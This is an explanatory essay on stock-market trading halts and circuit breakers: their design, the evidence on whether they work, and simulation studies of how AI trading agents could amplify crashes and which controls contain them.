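NYSE Arca, Nasdaq and other US exchanges began trading overnight at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026) reported. They still close at weekends and on holidays, but on weekdays they now close for only one hour, in the evening. Between April and June, overnight trading through brokers and banks made up 0.8% of the total. With so few orders waiting, one large sale can move a price a long way.

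The daytime halts don't cover overnight trading. LULD's ordinary bands apply from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and the market-wide rule applied during the same hours, according to the NYSE wording reprinted by BrokeAndBroker. The exchanges therefore proposed separate bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. Each stock's listing exchange would calculate its bands. The SEC approved the overnight bands, which are to be introduced in phases, in an order on the LULD plan's Amendment 27 (2026).

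Neither set of bands applies between 4 a.m. and 9:30 a.m., when companies often publish results. S&P 500 futures have their own limit outside US hours, as NBC Miami explains. They can't fall more than 7%, but trading can continue if someone is willing to buy at the limit.

### European volatility interruptions

European Union law requires every trading venue to be able to halt or restrict trading after a large price move, but lets each venue choose its thresholds. The EU has no counterpart to the US halt across all exchanges. Xetra, Frankfurt's electronic market, starts a volatility interruption when the next trade would fall outside either of two price ranges, one around the last traded price and a usually wider one around the last auction price. Xetra then collects orders for a few minutes and holds an auction.

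Because the second range doesn't follow every trade, it catches some slow slides that LULD would miss. Venues can also fit their ranges to each stock. But an interruption on one venue doesn't automatically stop trading in the same stock on others, so an investor in a hurry may sell there instead.

### Choosing the trigger and threshold

Price is the simplest trigger, since anyone can check it, but it gives little warning and doesn't show why the market is falling. *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) offers a reason to look at trading conditions as well. In its models, a buyer can place a market order, which accepts whatever price is available, or a limit order, which sets the highest price the buyer will pay. Neither lets the buyer take account of everything other traders are doing at that moment, so a huge volume of sales can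 push prices far from the level that fully informed buyers and sellers would agree on.

A well-designed halt may help by giving traders some of the information they lack. The case for a halt is strongest when sales have overwhelmed the market, and weaker when shares have fallen because of bad news that everyone understands. Order imbalances are therefore a plausible trigger, but a spoofer can fake them. Volume is no safer, since heavy volume in 2010 concealed a shortage of buyers. CME's Stop Logic avoids part of the problem by calculating how far waiting stop orders, which become active at a set price, would push the market.

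A low threshold interrupts ordinary trading, as in 1997, and a high one may never be reached, as in 2010. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) presents a model in which the halt rule itself makes a fall to the threshold more likely.

### Choosing the length and scope

The length of a halt should depend on what people need to do during it. Five seconds were enough for trading programs to reset in 2010, when there was no major news to absorb. An official advisory committee later warned that such a short pause might not be enough after big news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Firms that have to find cash or check whether a customer can pay need many minutes or longer. But every extra minute keeps investors from selling or hedging, so a short first pause that the exchange can extend is better than a long one for every disturbance.

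Deciding which markets a halt should cover is harder, because each market depends on prices in the others. In 2010 the NYSE slowed trading in some shares under its own rules while other exchanges carried on, and regulators suspected that this had made matters worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. Moser (1990) similarly objected that halting futures breaks the normal link between futures and share prices and takes away a tool investors use to manage risk. A halt should therefore cover every market through which the same selling can flow. That means every venue that trades a company's shares if the fault is in those shares alone, and futures and options as well if the whole index collapses. But a halt that wide also stops people whose trades have nothing to do with the problem.

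### Public or secret, automatic or discretionary

US exchanges publish their thresholds, so investors can plan for them and other markets can stop at the same moment. The Brady Commission's hope of discouraging reckless strategies also depends on investors knowing the rules. Secrecy makes it harder for traders to act just before a halt. Deutsche Börse, which runs Xetra, has traditionally kept the exact widths of its ranges for individual shares confidential. Secrecy is more practical for one venue than for a halt that many exchanges must carry out together.

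A market can lose 1.7% in fifteen seconds, and an automatic halt acts faster than any official. Traders also don't have to guess what officials will do. On the Monday of the 1987 crash, the last 100 points of an early-afternoon slide came after reports that the NYSE might close. The next day, a similar rumour contributed to CME's decision to stop trading.

The argument for discretion is that a person can sometimes tell a faulty program from a war or a bank failure. US rules allow more of this judgement when trading restarts, when there is more time for it. After a market-wide halt, the dealers responsible for NYSE-listed shares can reopen a stock by hand, even if that takes longer than the 15 minutes.

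## Judging whether trading halts work

Exchanges halt trading when prices are moving violently, and violent moves often die down by themselves. If a share's price is steadier ten minutes after a halt than ten minutes before, the halt may have helped, or the sellers may have finished selling. If the price is more volatile, traders may still be reacting to the news behind the move. A fair test would compare the market with how it would have behaved that day without a halt, which nobody can observe.

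Bigger shocks lead to trading pauses, so simply comparing shares with and without a pause can mislead. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, studied pauses at the morning opening in Tokyo and found that a pause reduced volatility by about 31% after allowing for these bigger shocks. Without that adjustment, shares with a pause were more volatile over the next half hour than shares without one.

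Comparing the market before and after a halt also misses any effect the rule has on trading before the halt. Investors usually know the thresholds and may trade differently as the market approaches one.

### The magnet effect

The finance scholar Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that a halt rule can itself cause halts. Investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt sell early and in large amounts, which pushes the price faster to the threshold that triggers a halt. This is called the magnet effect.

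Chen and colleagues showed that the effect can arise even when investors trade only to share risk. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports Chen's explanation, which comes down to four steps:

1. During a halt, investors cannot adjust their holdings, whatever news arrives, so owning shares becomes riskier.
2. As the market nears the threshold, some investors sell to avoid that risk.
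3. Other people have to take the shares, and they want a lower price for bearing the risk themselves.
4. The lower price brings the market closer to the threshold, so a halt becomes more likely and the remaining owners have more reason to sell.

Suppose investors would pay 2% less for shares they could not sell until tomorrow. If they see a 10% chance that the market will close early, the price drops by 0.2%. If they see a 50% chance, it drops by 1%. That extra fall takes the market nearer the threshold, which makes an early close more likely still. In the terms used earlier for the warehouse, the rule increases the loop gain, most of all when the market is already close to a halt.

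To test the model, Chen and his co-authors measured how E-mini futures traded between 2013 and 2020 at different distances from the nearest threshold. As the market got closer, trading volume rose, volatility rose at an increasing rate, and large downward moves became more likely. But a market that has fallen 6% is usually reacting to terrible news and would be volatile under any rules. Such days are also rare. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days after LULD began, all between 9 and 18 March 2020.

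Results from other countries are inconsistent. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) review several of them in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a study for the EU's markets regulator, ESMA. In Taiwan, prices clearly accelerated towards the upper daily limit but only weakly towards the lower one. In India, trading picked up near the lower limit but not the upper one.

Guillaumie and colleagues also describe a study by Brogaard and Roshak, which found no magnet effect in US shares. The SEC had introduced single-stock pauses in stages, so Brogaard and Roshak could compare shares already under the rule with those not yet covered. Extreme price moves became rarer and smaller under the rule. Well-informed traders held back some of their orders as a price approached the limit, because a pause would have stopped them from using what they knew. As a result, prices adjusted too little to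 their information.

The length of the halt may explain part of the disagreement. Most investors can tolerate a five-minute halt, but closing the market until the next day is much more frightening. On 27 October 1997, the first US market-wide halt began at 2:36 p.m., after a fall of 4.5%. Trading resumed at 3:06, and within 24 minutes the Dow fell another 200 points, triggering a second halt that closed the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group mentions a belief at the time that the selling had increased because the two thresholds were so close together and traders faced the prospect of an early close.

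### China, January 2016

China used the same design with thresholds even closer together. From 1 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would prevent anyone from trading until the next morning. In the US rules, the gap between the first halt and the closing of the market is 13 points.

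On 4 January, the first trading day under the rules, the market hit both thresholds. It hit them again on 7 January and closed half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rules that evening, and the index rose 2% the next day.

These events fit the magnet effect better than any others on record, but they don't prove it. Share prices had already fallen steeply in 2015, and Guillaumie and colleagues call a rush to sell before the halt only "a potential explanation". A one-day rebound is weak evidence that the rules had been holding prices down. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined both days and looked for effects that spread between A shares, which trade in yuan, and B shares, which trade in foreign currency. They concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price discovery, the process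 by which trading brings prices into line with what people know.

Chen argues that China set its threshold too tight. Chinese shares normally move more than American ones, so the threshold should have been wider than the US one, but it was narrower. A 5% fall was too common to justify halting all trading.

### Funds on 24 August 2015

A different problem appeared in the United States when the exchanges paused hundreds of connected securities individually. Many were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade on an exchange and represent a basket of other investments. Arbitrageurs keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they need reliable prices for both, so a pause in either can interrupt their trades.

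US shares opened sharply lower that morning amid fears about China's economy. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported 1,278 halts and 327 affected exchange-traded products, a category made up largely of ETFs. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quoted an estimate of more than 1,000 ETF halts, about 85% of the day's total. On those figures, trading in the average affected fund halted at least three times. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said that some funds had traded far below the value of their holdings.

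It is hard to say how much of this the pauses caused. Arbitrage would have been difficult anyway on a morning when many shares were slow to open. But according to the SEC's preliminary study, opening procedures and trading rules made the volatility worse. This is plausible because LULD calculates a separate band for each security, even though a fund's price depends on the prices of all the shares in it.

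Later evidence suggests that how a market reopens also matters. During the March 2020 halts, NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX extended a fund's reopening auction if the price was heading outside a set range, but Nasdaq did not. The MWCB Working Group found that funds without this protection were more likely to pause again within five or thirty minutes of reopening, and Nasdaq has since adopted it.

### March 2020 and April 2025

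The US market-wide halt, unused since 1997, stopped trading four times in ten days when the Covid-19 pandemic reached Europe and America:

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group reviewed the halts at the SEC's request and concluded that they worked as intended and apparently calmed the market without doing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu. All of them had an interest in the rules, but their report includes enough data for outsiders to dispute its conclusions.

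Its evidence is strongest on the mechanics of the halts. The exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But CME staff heard about each breach on a conference call and then halted index futures by hand, which took about a minute, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Options exchanges also had to cancel roughly 5,000 late trades.

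The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker. Prices became steadier afterwards, but the group compared the four days with January 2020 and with other turbulent days that spring, none of which had a 7% fall, so it can't tell whether prices would have settled as quickly without a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade association, also studied these events. According to Investment Executive, it found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed, but that the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) widened, which makes trading more expensive.

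The group also rejected a magnet effect at 7%, because the index kept falling after each halt and then stopped short of 13%, so neither threshold seemed to attract it. But a fall after a halt is weak evidence about whether people rushed to sell before it. On three of the four days, index futures had already fallen by their 5% overnight limit, and the market reached the threshold within six minutes of opening. On 16 March it took one second, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions. 18 March was the only one of the four days when the index approached the threshold slowly, over about two hours. The group's best example against a magnet effect is 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% and then rose.

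Chen thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. He saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold. Investors were working out what a pandemic would cost, which took months, and each halt gave them only 15 minutes to think.

Asian markets faced a similar shock on Monday 7 April 2025, after the United States announced sweeping tariffs. The Osaka Exchange halted Nikkei futures for ten minutes, and South Korea's exchange suspended computerised sell orders for five. Taiwan relies on a 10% limit on each share's daily price move. Its main index fell 9.7% on Monday and another 4% on Tuesday, while Japan's Nikkei fell 7.8% and then rebounded 6%. Taiwan's limit may have delayed part of the fall until Tuesday. But its market had also been closed for a holiday on the previous Thursday and Friday, so traders there had more news to react to, and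 Taiwanese and Japanese companies faced different tariffs.

### Studies that try to supply the comparison

Kasahara and Yamada describe an early study, published by Lee, Ready and Seguin in 1994, of trading halts in individual shares on the New York Stock Exchange. The study matched each halt with a "pseudo-halt", a period at the same time of day when the same share had moved by a similar amount relative to the market but had kept trading. On the first full trading day afterwards, volume was 230% higher after real halts than after pseudo-halts, and volatility was 50 to 115% higher. The study's weakness is that exchange officials chose when to halt a share, presumably when they knew that important news was coming, and such news would have caused heavy trading anyway.

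Automatic pauses remove that problem, because nobody chooses them. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, studied 195 pauses on Nasdaq between 2010 and 2014. They compared these with 1,755 sharp moves in the same shares from January 2009 to May 2010, before the pause rules existed. They measured how volatility changed around the pauses and subtracted the change around the earlier moves, a method called difference-in-differences.

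For about half an hour after a pause, volatility was about twice as high as after a comparable earlier move. Spreads were about 20% wider for an hour. Volatility was already higher in the half hour before trading stopped, as the magnet effect would predict. But the quantity of orders waiting near the best prices was about a quarter larger than in the earlier episodes, so some traders seem to have treated the coming pause as protection and stayed in the market.

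The two sets of price moves had different size thresholds. The pause rule required a 10% move until LULD began replacing it in April 2013, whereas the earlier moves only had to exceed 5%. Some of the extra volatility may therefore reflect larger shocks. Trading may also have changed between 2009 and 2014.

Kasahara and Yamada used a feature of the Tokyo rules to avoid comparing different years. Tokyo pauses trading in a share when its price moves by a set number of yen, which changes in steps with the share price. A limit of 30 yen is 3% of a 1,000-yen share but 2% of a 1,500-yen share, so the same bad news can pause one and leave the other trading. This difference has little to do with the companies' prospects, so it is close to random. That let them isolate the effect of the pause itself, using about 873,000 daily observations of large companies' shares from 2014 to 2021. Besides the drop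 in volatility, they found that spreads narrowed by about 0.08 percentage points.

This design is more convincing, but its scope is narrower. All the shares in the Tokyo data were subject to the rule, so the comparison leaves out any effect the rule has on how people trade before a pause. The pauses were also mild. Nearly all came at the opening, after moves of roughly 1.5 to 3%, and half lasted three minutes or less. A Tokyo pause can end as soon as new orders bring the price back within range, while an LULD pause lasts at least five minutes. Given these differences, the Tokyo and Nasdaq results could both be right.

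Guillaumie and colleagues had the widest coverage, with 8,896 halts on 20 European trading venues in 2016, but no comparison group. They considered using shares that had nearly reached a threshold, but many venues keep their thresholds secret. They also considered using similar companies' shares, but a halt in one share can affect the others. Instead, for about half of the halts, they compared the ten minutes before the halt with the ten minutes after. Volatility fell and spreads widened. The wider spreads are more informative than the lower volatility, because spreads should have narrowed if the market was simply settling down.

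Researchers can run the same market with and without a halt only in a laboratory. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman did this in an experiment published in 2001, in which people traded an invented asset in nine small markets. Some markets had temporary halts, some closed early after a large price move, and some had no interruptions. Because the researchers had set the asset's true value, they could measure how far prices strayed from it, and the rules made no significant difference to that distance. The threat of an early close did make people trade sooner. This supports the suspicion that closing a market for the day has a stronger magnet effect than pausing it, although the participants were not risking their savings.

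### Effects on shares that keep trading

A halt can be bad for the halted share and still be a useful buffer if it keeps trouble from spreading. Brugler and Linton found both effects on the London Stock Exchange. When a share had fallen, longer suspensions made trading in it worse afterwards. But suspensions reduced the spread of poor trading conditions to other shares in falling markets, though they increased it in rising markets.

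Evidence from the United States is less encouraging. Cui and Gozluklu, in *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, studied the trading pauses that followed the Flash Crash and found that traders who bet on relationships between shares can spread the disturbance to shares that are still trading. An investor who holds two related shares and can't sell one may sell the other instead.

Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a European share's main market halts, investors mostly stop trading it on smaller venues too, although they could in principle still sell it there. They wait for the main market to set a new price. The study's term for this is a "hidden" circuit breaker. The lack of a common European halt therefore matters less than it might seem, and one exchange's rule can, in practice, stop trading on venues that never adopted it.

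### Failed order books and real news

A halt is better suited to a share whose buyers have briefly disappeared, as in the Flash Crash, than to one that has fallen on real news. Price movements after the halt are a rough way to tell the two apart. In a study of NYSE halts from 1974 to 1988, summarised by Hautsch and Horvath, Bhattacharya and Spiegel found that prices tended to keep moving in the same direction after halts for news, but to reverse after halts for an imbalance between buy and sell orders.

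The most dependable benefit of a halt is that it collects orders from people willing to trade against the move, which a failed order book needs. In Tokyo, such orders reversed about 14% of the initial price change before trading began. On Nasdaq, more than half of the orders placed during a pause were still there when it ended, so they were mostly serious offers. Tokyo's pauses helped less when the whole market had moved sharply, or when a share had been falling or was already very volatile, probably because fewer people dared to buy.

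Halts that interrupt the response to news do worse. Winkelmann (2025) found that such halts in E-mini futures delayed the move to a new price, and that prices then systematically overshot. A longer halt may help if people use the time to learn something. Christie, Corwin and Harris, in *NASDAQ Trading Halts* (2002), studied halts that allowed companies to publish news. When trading resumed after five minutes of quoting prices, volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level. The rise was much smaller when trading resumed the next day after 90 minutes of quoting, but those traders also had a night to read the announcement.

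The two causes can also occur together. On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, European venues halted trading 1,250 times. The news was real and permanent. Yet after a run of halts in the same share, volatility fell and spreads narrowed by an average of 0.6 percentage points, whereas spreads in Europe usually widen. The halts may have given buyers the time they needed to return, even though the lower prices were justified. But there was no comparison group, so the panic may have been passing anyway.

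Halts therefore deserve limited trust. They can stop a large market within seconds and reopen it in an orderly way, and they can help when buyers are missing. They do not reliably reduce volatility, and they often make trading more expensive for a while. They did the clearest harm in China, where the threshold was too tight and reaching it ended trading for the day. The August 2015 pauses probably also did harm, by separating the prices of funds from those of the shares that determined their value.

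Even a well-placed halt hurts people who need to sell. In *Circuit breakers and market runs* (2024), Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter compare a price spiral to a bank run, in which people rush to get out because others are doing so. A 2015 paper with the same title, summarised by Guillaumie and colleagues, concluded that halts are most valuable when few investors urgently need cash. According to an earlier abstract of Chen's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt rule can leave investors better off if they trade mainly on irrational speculation, and worse off if they trade mainly to share risk.

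Chen recommends that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading, as well as at price, before they close a market. Under such a rule, the US exchanges might not have halted trading at all in March 2020.

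## Halts and caps for AI trading agents

Halts work best when buyers have briefly disappeared, and AI trading agents could make that happen more often. If thousands of agents all respond to the same news by selling, few traders are left to buy. The danger depends on how similarly the agents behave, and two studies of this seem at first to disagree.

### How alike AI agents are

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested seven language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, in 64 trading scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions. Some agreement between models is harmless. If a share worth $120 sells for $100, every sensible trader buys it, and the purchases correct the price. The researchers therefore removed the part of each model's orders explained by the gap between price and value, and checked whether the rest matched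 across models.

They did match, and more closely among models that scored higher on general tests of ability. This matters because independent errors cancel out in a large group, while shared errors do not. If each model's remainder has variance σ², and the average correlation between two models is ρ, the average of N models has

variance = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Averaging ten independent models would remove 90% of the variance, but averaging ten models like these removes a little under half, and averaging a million removes only slightly more.

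Models from the same company were not clearly more alike than models from different companies. If that is right, spreading agents across several providers will not make them independent. But the test was weak and could easily have missed a real effect, because only about three of the 21 pairs among the seven models were from the same company. The link with ability also rests on just these seven models, all weaker than the best ones now available.

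Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, found, more reassuringly, that language models herded less than finance professionals. They repeated a laboratory experiment, first run on 32 professionals, with four language models instead. Each participant got a private clue about an asset's value and could see earlier trades. Herding meant ignoring the clue to follow the crowd. The models relied on their own clue in 61 to 97% of decisions, depending on the set-up, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. They let earlier trades override it in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and in those cases the models traded against the trend.

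This independence sometimes cost the models money, because other people's trades contain information. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the models did follow earlier trades when doing so was profitable, though still not readily. Financial firms would probably tune their agents similarly, so real trading agents may herd more than the first result suggests. The models also shared the human habit of associating green with good news and red with bad, and gave very few rational answers when the colours were reversed.

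Hansen and Lee tested whether models copy other traders, and gave each model its own clue. Ross and colleagues tested whether models respond alike to the same information. Agents that never copy each other can still sell together because they have all read the same headline, and many agents in real markets will have read the same news.

Acting alike is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more models took part, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every model the same misleading commentary, which claimed that the official value estimate was 25 to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. Because the commentary also told the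 models to trade on the lower estimate, the result partly measures how readily they follow instructions.

### Hundreds of agents in one share

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, studied how AI trading agents affect a market and which halts contain the damage. They first recorded how three models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, managed a holding of 300 shares in a company. After an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation over its accounts, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

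Without a headline, the models behaved less alike. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its holding had already lost money. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold.

Wang and Saxena then used the probabilities of buying and selling they had measured to simulate an hour's trading by up to 800 agents in a share worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, which is about how long TradingAgents, a published design, takes to make one. The market also contained value traders, who knew what the share was worth and bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below $100.

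The researchers tested three shocks. One was a false headline. The second was a moderate sale by an outside seller, of 120,000 shares over ten minutes. The third was a large sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, which they modelled on the 2010 Flash Crash. The table gives the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek:

| | False headline | Moderate sale | Large sale |
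|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Agents with LULD | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Agents with loss and position limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Agents with an automatic freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The headline did so much damage because the agents sold so fast. In the moderate sale, the outside seller sold 200 shares a second. The value traders match that rate once the price is down $2.50, so the fall stops there. The 400 agents together also held 120,000 shares, but they tried to sell almost all of them within four minutes, at about 470 shares a second. At that rate, the same calculation gives a fall of nearly $6. The actual fall was larger, probably because the orders arrived in blocks of 300 shares and because, in this market, each sale moves the price more when trading is volatile.

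The danger also rose abruptly with the number of agents. The headline caused a fall of 5% or more in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300. A supervisor watching such a market while it had few agents would have had little warning.

### Why LULD never paused trading

Wang and Saxena ran the headline shock 300 times with a version of LULD switched on, using 200 or 400 agents and all three models, and it never paused trading. LULD's band follows the recent average price, so it can miss gradual falls, and the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes. A steady fall of 8% in four minutes pulls the average down by about 3%, which leaves the price only about 5% below the average, at the edge of the band. A pause starts only after the price has been there for 15 seconds. By then, most of the agents had sold.

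LULD did better in the large sale. It paused trading about twice per run and reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, still larger than the 9.2% fall in a market without agents.

The simulated rule is simpler than the real one. The real reference price moves in steps, so it lags further behind a falling price, which might produce a few more pauses. But Wang and Saxena describe their market as about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share, and many such shares have a 10% band, which would produce fewer pauses.

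### Freezing the agents instead of the market

The automatic freeze worked much better. It blocked the agents' orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell in one minute by more than three standard deviations of its one-minute changes in calm trading. A simple rule outside the language model triggered the freeze, so it could start before the model finished reasoning. After the false headline, the freeze cut the average deepest fall from about 9.6% to 1.1% with all three models. That figure covers the whole hour, so the freeze did not just delay the crash by ten minutes.

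Two features of the design explain the difference from LULD. First, the freeze is far more sensitive. One agent's sale of 300 shares moves the price by about 12 cents in a calm market, so a few sales in the same minute trigger the freeze while most agents still hold their shares. Second, the freeze stops only the agents, so the value traders keep buying, whereas a pause in all trading would stop them too.

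The loss and position limits also operated outside the model. No agent could hold more than 300 shares, and any agent that had lost 3% of a full position had to stop trading. These limits kept the agents from making the large sale worse. They helped less after the false headline, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The price still fell by at least 5% in 6% of runs. Requiring agents to confirm a headline with a second source prevented the headline crash but didn't help with the other two shocks, in which agents reacted to prices.

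A common alternative to a loss limit is a stop-loss, an order that sells a holding automatically once its price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena replaced their loss limit with a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales triggered other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered still more. In the terms used earlier, the loop gain had reached 1 or more. Portfolio insurance worked much the same way in 1987. The freeze did not help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. A loss limit for agents should therefore work as a kill switch, which stops the agent without selling its holding.

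Faster agents also made matters worse, so the safeguards need to be fast. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall in the large sale grew from 17.3% to 35.9%. They sold earlier in the fall, and the value traders had less time to absorb one round of sales before the next. With the freeze and the limits in place, the fall returned to 9.2%.

### What false halts cost

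A sensitive freeze also interrupts ordinary trading. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average. Gemini agents traded more, and it stopped them 2.4 times, for up to 24 minutes in total. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five reduced the averages to 0.2 stops for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. At that setting, the freeze and limits together still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

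With both controls, Gemini agents traded 4.1% of their holdings in a calm hour, down from 9.8%, mainly because of the position limit. Every agent started with 300 shares, so a 300-share limit prevented it from buying. When Wang and Saxena raised the limit to 600, trading returned to 9.8% and the protection was almost unchanged. The freezes therefore seem to have delayed trades more than they prevented them.

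A freeze could also trap investors when bad news is true. Wang and Saxena tested this by cutting the share's real value by 8%. Without controls, the agents drove the price 9.6 to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors did worse than they would have by keeping their shares. With the freeze and the limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

That result depends heavily on the value traders, who always know the right price and never run out of money. With them in the market, any deep fall is a mistake, so stopping the sellers is nearly always right. Real buyers may be as uncertain as the sellers, as they were in March 2020, and some withdraw when prices swing. The simulation therefore shows that a fast freeze can stop agents from causing a needless crash, but it is much weaker evidence that a freeze keeps investors safe when nobody knows what a share is worth.

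The crash did not depend on one choice of settings. When Luna made each decision live, 200 agents crashed the market in nine of ten runs, the same as in the simulation based on its recorded answers. Mixing the three models reduced the fall in the large sale from 17.3% to 12.8%, because Luna, unlike the others, did not sell on price alone. Mixing barely helped after the headline, because all three models sold on it.

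Spreading the sales over time helped more. When each agent traded on its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs instead of all of them. But 600 agents still crashed it in 97% of runs, so varying the timing let the market handle more agents but did not eliminate the risk of a crash.

### Savings managed by AI

A slower version of the same problem could arise if AI agents manage people's savings. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates clients whose agents choose among 20 US shares and cash. The agents form opinions about individual shares, but many also follow automatic risk rules. Half of them sell shares when the market becomes more volatile than a set target. Three in ten halve their shareholdings once the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. In the basic version, they make these trades within a day.

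Kohli used a measure of tail liquidation, or selling in rare, severe episodes: how far the agents' own trading pushed down the share index in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When agents managed 5% of the market, their trading lowered the index by about 1.4%, beyond any fall that would have happened anyway. This was roughly one and a half to two times the effect of traditional automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on different days.

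He then tested ways to reduce it:

| Measure | Change in tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Carry out each trade over five days | −24% |
| Give agents different risk thresholds | −52% |
| Cap the agents' share of trading on heavy days | −35% |
| All three together | −63% |
| Spread clients over ten equal AI providers | No effect |

The three successful measures all stop agents from selling at the same moment. Giving agents different thresholds works best against rules based on volatility. Every agent sees the same rise in volatility, and trading more slowly doesn't change that signal, but agents with different thresholds respond to it on different days. Slower trading works best against rules based on losses, which trigger large sales all at once. Spreading those sales over a week gives new buyers time to arrive, so prices fall less and fewer other clients reach their loss limits.

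The cap takes effect when the agents' combined orders reach 20% of a normal day's trading, and then limits them to 10%. It applied on about 15% of days when used alone, and on 0.7% when combined with the other two measures. A tighter cap achieved nearly as much as all three measures together, but it restricted trading on more than half of all days.

Diversifying providers failed because the index falls when agents reduce all their shareholdings together, and the risk rules make them do that whichever company's model they use. An agent's preference for one share over another doesn't lower the index, because the agent buys the first and sells the second, which moves money within the market. Diversity was also hard to achieve. Kohli estimated that with today's dominant chatbot provider, any number of clients would hold about as many independent opinions as two people, and that perfect diversity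 among providers would raise that only to 3.5. He took the underlying correlation between models from Ross and colleagues, so his estimate shares the weaknesses of theirs.

Diversity among providers helps when one of them fails. Kohli gave the agents of a single provider falsely pessimistic views for five days. The index fell by about 1.05% at worst if that provider served 80% of clients, and by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When the same error reached every provider, diversity made no difference, but the three timing measures together roughly halved the fall.

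The 63% figure varied little within the model, staying between 59 and 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. The cost to clients is less certain. Kohli found no measurable cost, but his estimates under those assumptions ranged from a loss of about 1% a year to a gain of nearly 3%.

Kohli's results and Wang and Saxena's both come from simulations. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and don't use a language model to make decisions. His other investors appear only as a formula for how prices respond to sales, so nobody in the model can profit by selling ahead of the agents or step in to buy from them. The two simulations also make different assumptions about large sales. In Kohli's, each additional share sold moves the price less than the one before, which limits any spiral. When he removed that assumption, the agents did far more damage. Neither set of percentages is a forecast, but both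 simulations support breaking up simultaneous selling directly instead of relying on a variety of models.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, are more pessimistic about such buffers. They argue mathematically that the risk from a shared model does not shrink as the number of agents grows, and that no monitoring or circuit breaker can reduce the chance of an irreversible disaster. They say that requires measures taken beforehand, such as limiting how many firms depend on one model. Their proof assumes that nobody can intercept the irreversible action, so it doesn't apply to a sale that a freeze blocks in time. It does apply to a single order that does its damage before a halt can stop it.

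### What central banks are doing

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in April 2026 and said it was already running simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

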